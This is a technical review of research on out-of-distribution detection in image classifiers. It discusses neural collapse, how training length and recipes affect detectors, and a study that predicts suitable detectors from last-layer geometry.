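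In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) compared three scores over one training run: the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit and the length of the feature vector. In open-set recognition, a classifier must recognise its training classes and reject inputs from unseen classes. They trained a small convolutional network on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as unseen classes.

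The features of known classes grew much longer during training than those of unseen classes. Longer features can raise the cross-entropy loss when the network is wrong, so training tends to keep the features of uncertain examples short. Images of unseen classes often resemble these examples. The largest logit keeps much of this difference in length, while the softmax removes most of it. For example, doubling the logits 8, 0, 0 doubles the largest logit but raises the maximum softmax probability only from 0.9993 to almost exactly 1. The softmax score was noticeably worse in their run.

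This shows how longer training could help one score more than another, but it can't explain the decline in the energy score, which also depends on the size of the logits.

The effect of a change in training also depended heavily on the detector in Krumpl and colleagues' broader study of 56 ResNet-50 networks. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among the training recipe, the detector and the type of OOD data. The recipe alone accounted for 9.7% and the detector alone for 7.1%, while their interaction, the part that depends on the particular combination of recipe and detector, accounted for 21.1%. But the study compared finished networks, so it doesn't show that the detector determines how detection changes between epochs 60 and 350.

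To test that, researchers would need to record the training error, NC1 and several detectors' performance at each checkpoint of a single run. The studies above each cover part of this. Vaze and colleagues followed three scores without NC1, Ben Ammar and colleagues followed NC1 and the angles between familiar and OOD features, and Haas and colleagues related collapse to one detector. If the choice of detector explains the conflict, the energy score should get worse at the checkpoints where the feature density improves. If timing explains it, both should get worse before the terminal phase and recover during it.

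### Layers are not moments in training

Part of the conflict comes from treating different comparisons as the same. Harun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between NC1 and detection error across the layers of a trained network, all of which had trained for the same time.

Their small vision transformer gives another example. Its projector's output had an NC1 of 2.75 and an average FPR95 of 83.2%, compared with 5.77 and 90.9% for its encoder's features. The projector was more collapsed and detected better, but it was also the deeper layer. More than half of the difference in average FPR95 came from CIFAR-100, where the projector had an FPR95 of 60.8% and the encoder 96.8%. On aircraft, both layers did equally badly, at 99.1%.

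A user could learn from these results which layer to use, but not when to stop training, so the results are compatible with a late decline in detection. The study's design directly supports this explanation, but the explanation doesn't apply to Haas and colleagues, who did track collapse during training.

### Do different OOD data explain the conflict?

Differences between the OOD datasets can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both studies tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN images. Tajwar and colleagues found that detection was worse after long training, while Haas and colleagues found that it was better in more collapsed networks.

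The type of OOD data could still matter in other comparisons. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates the features' variation in a few directions, which helps separate the training classes but makes the network fail to detect structurally simple OOD inputs. If so, stronger collapse might make unfamiliar animals easier to detect but handwritten digits harder.

Some results from Krumpl and colleagues fit this idea. AUROC often varied most between their networks on data that should be easy, such as handwritten digits and synthetic images. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from intermediate layers, varied less on these data, possibly because earlier layers retain information that the last layer loses. However, the interaction between training recipe and type of OOD data explained only 3.4% of the variation in AUROC, about a sixth of the share explained by the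 interaction between recipe and detector. The study didn't vary collapse separately, so its results can't show that collapse caused the difficulty with simple images.

### Is accuracy the hidden variable?

Accuracy and collapse usually both increase during training. If higher accuracy improved detection, collapse could appear to help only because more accurate networks are also more collapsed.

Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for unseen ones. They tested the maximum softmax probability and two versions of a more specialised method on standard open-set benchmarks, using the same kind of network. The figure appears to combine datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from unseen digits, while small photographs of 20 object classes are hard in both respects. Such differences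 would produce a high correlation even if raising a network's accuracy on one dataset did not improve detection.

Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by keeping the training classes fixed. Across several kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes close to the training classes and 0.63 for more distant ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both groups. But the ResNets differ in size, so even this comparison doesn't show what happens when one network trains for longer.

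Vaze and colleagues trained longer to improve both measures. The table gives their results on TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, using the largest-logit score. Each row keeps the useful changes from the rows above.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, step schedule | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
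| 600 epochs, with two restarts of the learning rate | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |

Training for 600 epochs instead of 200 improved AUROC by 1.6 points, but the longer schedule also reset the learning rate to its initial value at epochs 200 and 400. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class below 1, added 4.6 points. The main text attributes this 4.6-point gain to longer training, but according to the detailed results, both networks trained for 600 epochs and differed only in label smoothing.

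The 600-epoch run also involves fewer updates than the 200-epoch CIFAR-10 runs of Tajwar and colleagues. With 500 training images for each of the 20 classes and batches of 128, it takes about 47,000 updates, while theirs took about 78,000. Vaze and colleagues may have stopped before further training became harmful.

They explain the link to accuracy through calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated network has low confidence on inputs it is likely to misclassify, and they expect it to have low confidence on unseen classes too. But calibration on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar ones. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC. Even this weak correlation came mostly from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them.

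### When higher accuracy stops helping

Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, so the networks did not differ in architecture or training classes. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the baseline accuracy of 76.19%, −0.082 for networks from that accuracy upward, and 0.04 for all the networks together.

The negative correlation is very weak, with a magnitude of 0.04. The reported p-values are far below 0.001, but a correlation this small reaches 0.001 only with almost 7,000 independent observations. The calculation must therefore treat each combination of network, detector and test set as a separate observation, even though results from the same network aren't independent.

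The positive correlation also has a limited meaning because most of the networks below the baseline accuracy had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and makes the logits of different classes more alike. They aren't ordinary networks stopped early, so the rise and fall across networks doesn't show what happens during a training run.

Individual networks show more clearly that accuracy can't be the whole explanation:

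| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with no image changes, in effect ordinary training | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| AugMix, which combines altered versions of one image | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| A2 recipe from the timm software library | 79.86% | 86.74% |
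| A1h recipe from the same library | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2, which combines several techniques | 80.92% | 74.33% |

A2 and A1h differ by 0.3 points in accuracy and 11 points in AUROC. MixUp and AugMix are even closer in accuracy but differ by more than 5 AUROC points.

Misclassified familiar images don't explain the decline at high accuracy either. For the maximum softmax probability, average AUROC was 90.7% on correctly classified familiar images and 67.7% on misclassified ones. If those values stayed the same, raising accuracy by 5 percentage points would improve overall AUROC by only about 1.2 points. For the nearest-neighbour score, the gain would be 0.3 points. AUROC also rose and then fell when Krumpl and colleagues considered only correctly classified images, so the recipes must change the scores themselves.

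### Compressed features are not necessarily collapsed

To find out why some accurate networks detect badly, Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of the baseline with those from MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. TorchVision 2 combines both mixing techniques with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging over training. The total variance and average length of the features fell from the baseline through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. The share of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times larger under TorchVision 2 than in the baseline.

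Detection also got worse in that order. With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the largest logit's FPR95 was 30.6% for the baseline, 57.7% for MixUp, 70.9% for CutMix and 77.5% for TorchVision 2. ReAct, a detector that limits unusually high activations, did much better than the largest logit on the baseline (16.8%) but worse on TorchVision 2 (88.6%). The nearest-neighbour score and GRAM, which don't depend on particular activation sizes, were more stable.

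It would be easy to read these results as harm from strong collapse. But total variance includes the spread between classes as well as within them, and it falls if the network simply makes all features smaller. NC1 doesn't change in that case. Krumpl and colleagues also found fewer effective dimensions, using the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

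Here $\lambda_i$ is the features' variance along the $i$-th principal direction. A fully collapsed network with 1,000 equally large classes has equal variance in 999 directions, which gives a participation ratio of 999, so a falling ratio can mean the features are moving away from the simplex. Without NC1 values, these measurements show that heavily regularized recipes compress the features, but not that they strengthen neural collapse.

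The recipes also differ in more than training length. PixMix, which mixes training images with complex patterns, comes closest to a test of length because it appears with two schedules. Going from 90 to 180 epochs raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered mean AUROC from 88.1% to 87.3% and raised FPR95 from 44.6% to 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues also found higher accuracy with worse detection within single runs. But each PixMix schedule has only one network, so a difference this small could be chance.

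MoCo v3, which learns features without labels before training a classifier on them, showed no such decline. As this first stage grew from 100 to 300 to 1,000 epochs, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.8% to 74.6%, and AUROC from 84.1% to 85.3% to 85.6%. The additional epochs used no labels, so they couldn't make the network memorize labels or directly train it to map each class to a single point. Longer training may be less harmful when it doesn't involve fitting labels, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to establish this.

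## Can collapse measurements choose the detector without out-of-distribution data?

If the effect of collapse depends on the detector, measuring collapse might help a user choose one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this in a study first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They measured the last-layer geometry of trained networks, recorded which detectors worked best on each, and fitted a model to predict good detectors from the geometry. The predictions carried over from one convolutional network to another. On vision transformers, ImageNet models and self-supervised networks, they were mostly no better than random choices.

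### The networks, the data and the detectors

The study used 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, 56 ResNet-18 networks, and 40 ViTs that were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones. The networks also differed in training method:

- ConfidNet trains an ordinary classifier, then adds a small network that learns to predict the probability of the correct class.
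- DeVries, named after one of its inventors, lets the network replace part of its prediction with the correct label, at a cost. For each input, the network learns a confidence value that sets how much of the prediction the label replaces.
- Deep Gamblers adds an output for abstaining, with a payoff that makes abstaining worthwhile on hard images.

Each method trained the VGG-13 networks for a fixed number of epochs, between 250 and 470. The results therefore apply to networks at the end of training and don't show how the best detector changes during training.

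The OOD datasets fall into near, mid and far groups by CLIP distance. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid group contains SVHN and the scene collections iSUN and LSUN, and the far group contains a set of textures and Places365, which is also a scene collection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that a dataset's distance in CLIP's feature space may not match its difficulty for the classifier, which may rely on different visual cues.

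Of the 22 detectors, 11 are head-side scores and 11 are feature-side scores. They include the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score, NECO, NCI and ViM, but not the plain nearest-neighbour score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned the detectors' settings using only ID images.

### The cost measure

They scored each detector by AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and the generalized risk is the share of all inputs that are accepted failures. AUGRC averages this risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the OOD tests, every OOD input counts as a failure. The only ID inputs included are those the network classified correctly, so flagging the network's ordinary mistakes doesn't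 affect a detector's score.

An older measure, AURC, instead uses the selective risk, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines as the error among accepted inputs only. If a detector accepts 10 of 100 inputs and two of those 10 are failures, the selective risk is 20% but the generalized risk is 2%. One very confident failure can therefore dominate AURC at low coverage, while AUGRC gives it less weight.

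AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs in the test, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = \pi(1-\pi)\,(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2$$

The AUGRC is half the probability that, when two inputs are drawn at random, the one with the higher score is a failure. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.150. Even a perfect detector has an AUGRC of 0.125, because at high coverage it must accept some OOD inputs.

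Within a single test, $\pi$ is the same for all detectors, so AUGRC and AUROC rank them identically. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report AUGRC in thousandths, so the example would be 150. One such unit equals 0.4 AUROC points when the two groups are the same size, and more when they are not. Many of the differences in the results below are only one or two units.

### Ties for first place

Differences between the leading detectors are often too small to separate from noise, so the study looks for groups of tied winners. It ranks the detectors within each test and averages the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow. If they do, Conover's test compares each pair. The top group includes the best detector, and no two detectors in the group differ significantly.

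In a worked example with six detectors and 15 tests, an entropy-based score called GEN had an average rank of 1.67, a learned confidence score 2.20 and the maximum softmax probability 3.07. GEN was significantly better than the softmax probability, but the learned confidence score did not differ significantly from either. The top group was therefore GEN and the learned confidence score.

A detector's inclusion in a top group is more reliable than its exclusion. With 22 detectors there are 231 pairs, and the study tests each at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied a correction, all 48 top groups for OOD detection kept their original members, but the average size grew from 2.8 to 5.0. Many excluded detectors may therefore be as good as those included. The choice of measure mattered less, as the detector with the best AUGRC was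 still in the top group under FPR95 in 83% of cases.

### Which detectors suit which geometry?

On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near OOD data. On mid and far data, two scores based on angles and decision boundaries became more competitive. The simpler one, class typical matching (CTM), is the largest cosine between the features and any class's row of weights:

$$s_{\text{CTM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{w_c \cdot h(x)}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

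The fast decision boundary detector (fDBD) measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between the predicted class $\hat y$ and the other classes, relative to their distance from the global mean:

$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat y} \frac{|(w_{\hat y}-w_c)\cdot h(x) + b_{\hat y}-b_c|}{\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x)-\mu_G\rVert}$$

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that far OOD images sometimes produce unusually long features, which raise the energy score and the largest logit even when the direction is wrong. CTM ignores feature length, and fDBD largely corrects for it.

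On the ViTs, most of the leading scores measure how badly a low-dimensional model of the training features reconstructs a new feature. One of these, kernel PCA reconstruction error, allows for curved structure and was in the top group on mid OOD data for three of the four ID datasets. On far OOD data, the leading scores included ViM and its residual, which is the length of the part of a feature that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

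### Eight measurements of collapse

The study describes each network by eight numbers, all computed from its training data and weights. Lower values mean stronger collapse. The table gives the averages for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Measurement | Definition | VGG-13 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal lengths, class means | Standard deviation of the lengths over their average | 0.027 | 0.087 |
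| Unequal lengths, weights | The same for the rows of $W$ | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Unequal angles, class means | Standard deviation of the pairwise cosines | 0.065 | 0.251 |
| Unequal angles, weights | The same for the rows of $W$ | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Distance from simplex angles, class means | Average of $\lvert\cos + 1/(C-1)\rvert$ over pairs | 0.245 | 0.377 |
| Distance from simplex angles, weights | The same for the rows of $W$ | 0.246 | 0.288 |
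| Within-class variability | NC1 divided by $C$ once more | 0.0081 | 0.0120 |
| Lack of self-duality | $2 - 2\cos(W, M)$ | 0.032 | 1.269 |

In the last row, $M$ holds the centred class means, and the cosine treats each matrix as one long vector. The row's value is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 for none, so the reported values correspond to cosines of 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 for the ViT. The ViT's weights are about as regular as those of VGG-13, but its class means are much less aligned with them.

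The reported values for the simplex angles don't fit their definition. Centred class means of equal length add up to zero, so their average cosine is exactly $-1/(C-1)$. The cosines' average distance from that value therefore can't exceed their standard deviation. On VGG-13 the lengths are almost equal and the standard deviation is 0.065, yet the reported distance is 0.245. The number may still be useful for prediction, but it probably doesn't measure what its name suggests.

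Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that scores based on class prototypes or boundaries do better when collapse and self-duality are strong, while scores based on gradients or reconstruction do better when collapse is weak. The clearest argument is for CTM, and it is the same as the argument for NCI's alignment term. But CTM doesn't subtract the global mean, so its cosine can stay below 1 even under exact collapse.

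The explanations for individual datasets are weaker, because they depend on the paper's extra division of NC1 by $C$. The paper attributes CTM's success on TinyImageNet partly to very tight classes, and fDBD's success on CIFAR-100 partly to looser ones. Neither version of NC1 fully supports both explanations. With the extra division, TinyImageNet has the lowest value, at 0.0021, but CIFAR-100 doesn't look looser than CIFAR-10. Without it, CIFAR-100 is the least collapsed of the four datasets, but TinyImageNet is also less collapsed than CIFAR-10, with an NC1 of 0.42, about five times as high.

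### Do networks with similar geometry favour the same detectors?

The Mantel test answers this question for all the detectors at once:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of networks in the eight measurements, after putting these on a common scale.
2. Rank the detectors on each network by AUGRC. The distance between two rankings is one minus their rank correlation.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances.
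4. Shuffle the networks in one set 9,999 times and count how often the correlation is at least as high.

The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70 and statistically significant for every training method. Accuracy alone could produce such a correlation, since networks that fit their data better tend to be more collapsed, and different detectors may also work better on them. The study therefore repeated the test after removing the part of both distances that other variables explain. As a proxy for accuracy, it used AUGRC, which measures how well the softmax probability separates correct from incorrect predictions on ID images and depends on both accuracy and ranking.

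| Networks | No control | ID performance | ID dataset | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, ConfidNet | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| VGG-13, DeVries | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| VGG-13, Deep Gamblers | 0.37 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| ViT | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Differences in ID performance explain only a small part of the correlation. The dataset explains more, and for Deep Gamblers it explains all of it. According to the paper's main text, three of the four correlations remain after controlling for both ID performance and dataset. In the detailed results, all four remain under that test, and three remain when controlling for the dataset alone. Among the ViTs, controlling for learning rate, ID performance and dataset together reduced the correlation to 0.09, which is not significant.

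Another test compared VGG-13 networks that were trained on the same dataset and differed only in training method. Networks that differed more in geometry also differed more in their top groups, with correlations of 0.61 without dropout and 0.49 with it. The relationship was weaker on near-OOD data, and it did not appear when the networks differed only in their use of dropout.

The distance of the weights from simplex angles correlated more strongly with the rankings (0.68 to 0.77) than NC1 did by itself (0.34 to 0.49). But that distance partly reflects the number of classes. On VGG-13 it was 0.246 for ten classes, 0.141 for 20, and about 0.067 for both 100 and 200. Some of its predictive power may therefore come from identifying the dataset.

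### From measurements to a shortlist

The predictor consists of a separate logistic regression for each detector $m$:

$$p_m(\phi) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_m\cdot\phi+\beta_{m,0})}}$$

Here $\phi$ contains the eight measurements, and $\beta_m$ and $\beta_{m,0}$ are the fitted coefficients. The training label is 1 if the detector was in the top group and 0 otherwise. Each network setting contributes three examples with the same measurements, one each for near, mid and far OOD data. The predictor therefore estimates how often a detector is in the top group across the three kinds of OOD data, and it produces one shortlist per network, containing every detector with $p_m \ge 0.5$.

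The coefficients partly match the geometric explanation. Strong self-duality raises the probability for CTM and lowers it for fDBD. But lower within-class variability raises the probability for both, whereas the paper had linked fDBD's success on CIFAR-100 to higher within-class variability.

The measurements hardly matter for some detectors. The fit gives extra weight to the rarer label, so a detector ends up near 0.5 if the geometry doesn't help predict whether it wins, regardless of how often it does. This happened on every ResNet-18 for predictive entropy and NNGuide, which both stayed close to 0.5. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the similarity to nearby training features. Both detectors still entered 64% of the shortlists, by a margin of less than 0.007.

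### A set-regret calculation

Set-regret is the gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the shortlist $S$ and the best of all 22:

$$R = \min_{m\in S}\text{AUGRC}_m - \min_m \text{AUGRC}_m$$

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier work through one case, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with the ConfidNet method and tested on iSUN scenes.

1. The predictor shortlists nine detectors: fDBD, the maximum softmax probability, CTM, kernel PCA reconstruction error, a Mahalanobis score on length-one features, collision entropy, ViM, predictive entropy and NNGuide.
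2. The best of the nine is CTM, with an AUGRC of 175.89.
3. CTM is also the best of all 22, so set-regret is 175.89 − 175.89 = 0.

Another version of the predictor, which also took the dataset and the OOD group as inputs, shortlisted only fDBD, NNGuide and predictive entropy. The best of the three was NNGuide, at 175.92, so the shortlist's set-regret was 0.03.

Even with a set-regret of zero, the user can end up with a detector that isn't the best, because they have to deploy one of the nine and set-regret doesn't depend on which one. fDBD, at 177.83, had the highest predicted probability and would be 1.94 units worse than the best detector. The softmax probability came next and would be 4.29 units worse. Picking one of the nine at random would be 3.5 units worse on average, compared with 8.5 for a random pick from all 22. Most of that improvement comes from leaving out the two worst detectors.

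A long shortlist also does well by chance. A random set of nine detectors would include CTM 41% of the time, and its average set-regret here would be only about 0.8.

### How well did the shortlists transfer?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it unchanged to ResNet-18. The shortlists contained about eight detectors on average. The table gives the mean set-regret:

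| OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Best fixed detector (CTM) | Random shortlist of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

Much of the paper's headline 55% to 80% reduction in regret compared with the best fixed detector comes from choosing eight detectors instead of one. On mid data, a random shortlist lowers regret from 3.56 to 1.38, and using the geometry to choose the shortlist lowers it only a further 0.50, to 0.88. The comparison with CTM is also uneven, because always deploying CTM gives a regret of 3.56, while the shortlist gives 0.88 only if the user picks its best detector every time.

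The advantage over random shortlists better measures what the geometry adds. It was small but statistically significant for all three groups. If the tests had equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, it would amount to 0.2 to 0.4 AUROC points.

The benefit came from the feature-side detectors. When the study considered only these, the predicted shortlists had a regret of 0.87 to 1.76, compared with 5.32 to 8.59 for random ones. Some feature-side detectors fail badly on these networks, so avoiding them matters. Among head-side detectors, the predicted shortlists were no better than random. On TinyImageNet, CTM alone was at least as good as the shortlist because it was close to the best detector.

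The ResNet-18 test compares the shortlists with single detectors and with random sets, but not with a fixed set of the eight detectors that won most often on VGG-13. If that fixed set did as well as the shortlists, a user could skip the collapse measurements.

### What does "without OOD data" mean here?

Using the predictor on a new network doesn't require OOD data or knowing whether the unfamiliar inputs will be near or far. But the predictor first has to be trained on labels, which came from testing detectors on OOD data with many VGG-13 networks. Those results may not apply to a very different kind of image.

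The ResNet-18 test was also close to the training conditions, because it changed the architecture but kept the same ID datasets, training methods and OOD datasets. If the measurements reveal which dataset a network was trained on, the predictor can recommend the detector that worked for that dataset on VGG-13. To rule this out, researchers could leave one ID dataset out of the predictor's VGG-13 training data and test the predictor on ResNet-18 networks trained on that dataset.

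The predictor also can't process a single network. It standardizes each measurement within an architecture, by subtracting the average over a pool of networks and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, a within-class variability of 0.010 becomes +1 in a pool with an average of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.002, but −1 if the average is 0.012 instead. Because a standard deviation can't be calculated from one network, its owner would need other networks of the same architecture, trained on a similar range of datasets, and a different pool could produce a different shortlist.

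Choosing one detector from the shortlist requires another rule. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest taking the one with the lowest AUGRC on the training networks, but acknowledge that this gives up the safety of having several candidates.

### Where the transfer fails

The study also applied the VGG-13 predictor to fine-tuned ViTs and to classifiers trained on the frozen features of self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. The best fixed detector in this table is the one that did best on the test results themselves, so no user could have known it in advance:

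| Networks | OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT | Near | 1.44 | 5.85 | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuned ViT | Mid | 4.04 | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| Fine-tuned ViT | Far | 3.43 | 5.90 | 1.03 |
| Self-supervised | Near | 4.32 | 6.03 | 1.84 |
| Self-supervised | Mid | 1.63 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| Self-supervised | Far | 8.08 | 0.85 | 1.28 |

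On the ViTs, random shortlists had lower regret than the predictor's in every group, apparently because the predictor had learned which detectors win on convolutional networks. Kernel PCA reconstruction error was most often the best detector, winning 22% of the ViT tests, but it appeared in only 28% of the predictor's shortlists, while fDBD appeared in 72%. Standardizing the measurements makes a ViT look like a typical VGG-13, even though the ViT's self-duality is far weaker. Training the predictor on ViTs from other ID datasets didn't solve the problem.

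For the self-supervised networks, the shortlists beat both alternatives on mid data but failed badly on far data. Most of that failure came from SuperCIFAR-100, where their regret on far data was 26.25, compared with 0.06 for the best fixed detector.

On 47 pretrained ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. Much of this result is due to one detector, the Mahalanobis score on length-one features, which was the best choice in 34% of the tests but rarely entered a top group on the smaller datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that, in their data, the measurements select detectors well only between closely related convolutional networks.

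### Choosing from descriptions instead

*MetaOOD* (2024) selects a detector without measuring the network. It uses a language model to turn descriptions of datasets and detectors into vectors, and learns from past results which detectors tend to work on which kinds of data. For a new dataset, it recommends one detector within seconds.

The method is called unsupervised, but like the collapse predictor, it depends on earlier tests with OOD data. For a new case, it uses a description instead, which is available even for a single network, so the user doesn't need a pool of similar ones. But two networks with the same description get the same recommendation, even if one has collapsed much further than the other or was trained with a recipe that the description omits. Krumpl and colleagues found that the recipe can strongly affect which detector works best.

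*MetaOOD* also recommends a single detector, which a user can apply directly, and leaves lists of several detectors to future work. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier discuss the method but don't use it as a baseline. A fair comparison would require the collapse predictor to choose one detector too, and would measure how much detection performance that choice loses on the same networks.

### The missing causal test

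None of these results shows that collapse determines which detector works best. A training method changes the network's geometry, loss and confidence, and any of these could favour a different detector. To settle this, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest training networks with controlled degrees of collapse, for example with the method of Harun and colleagues, and checking whether the best detectors change as predicted.

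Based on the fitted coefficients, fDBD should become more competitive and CTM less so if researchers weakened self-duality and kept the other measurements the same. Changing NC1 alone would be a poor test of the predictor, because the angles between the weights were more closely related to the rankings than NC1 was.
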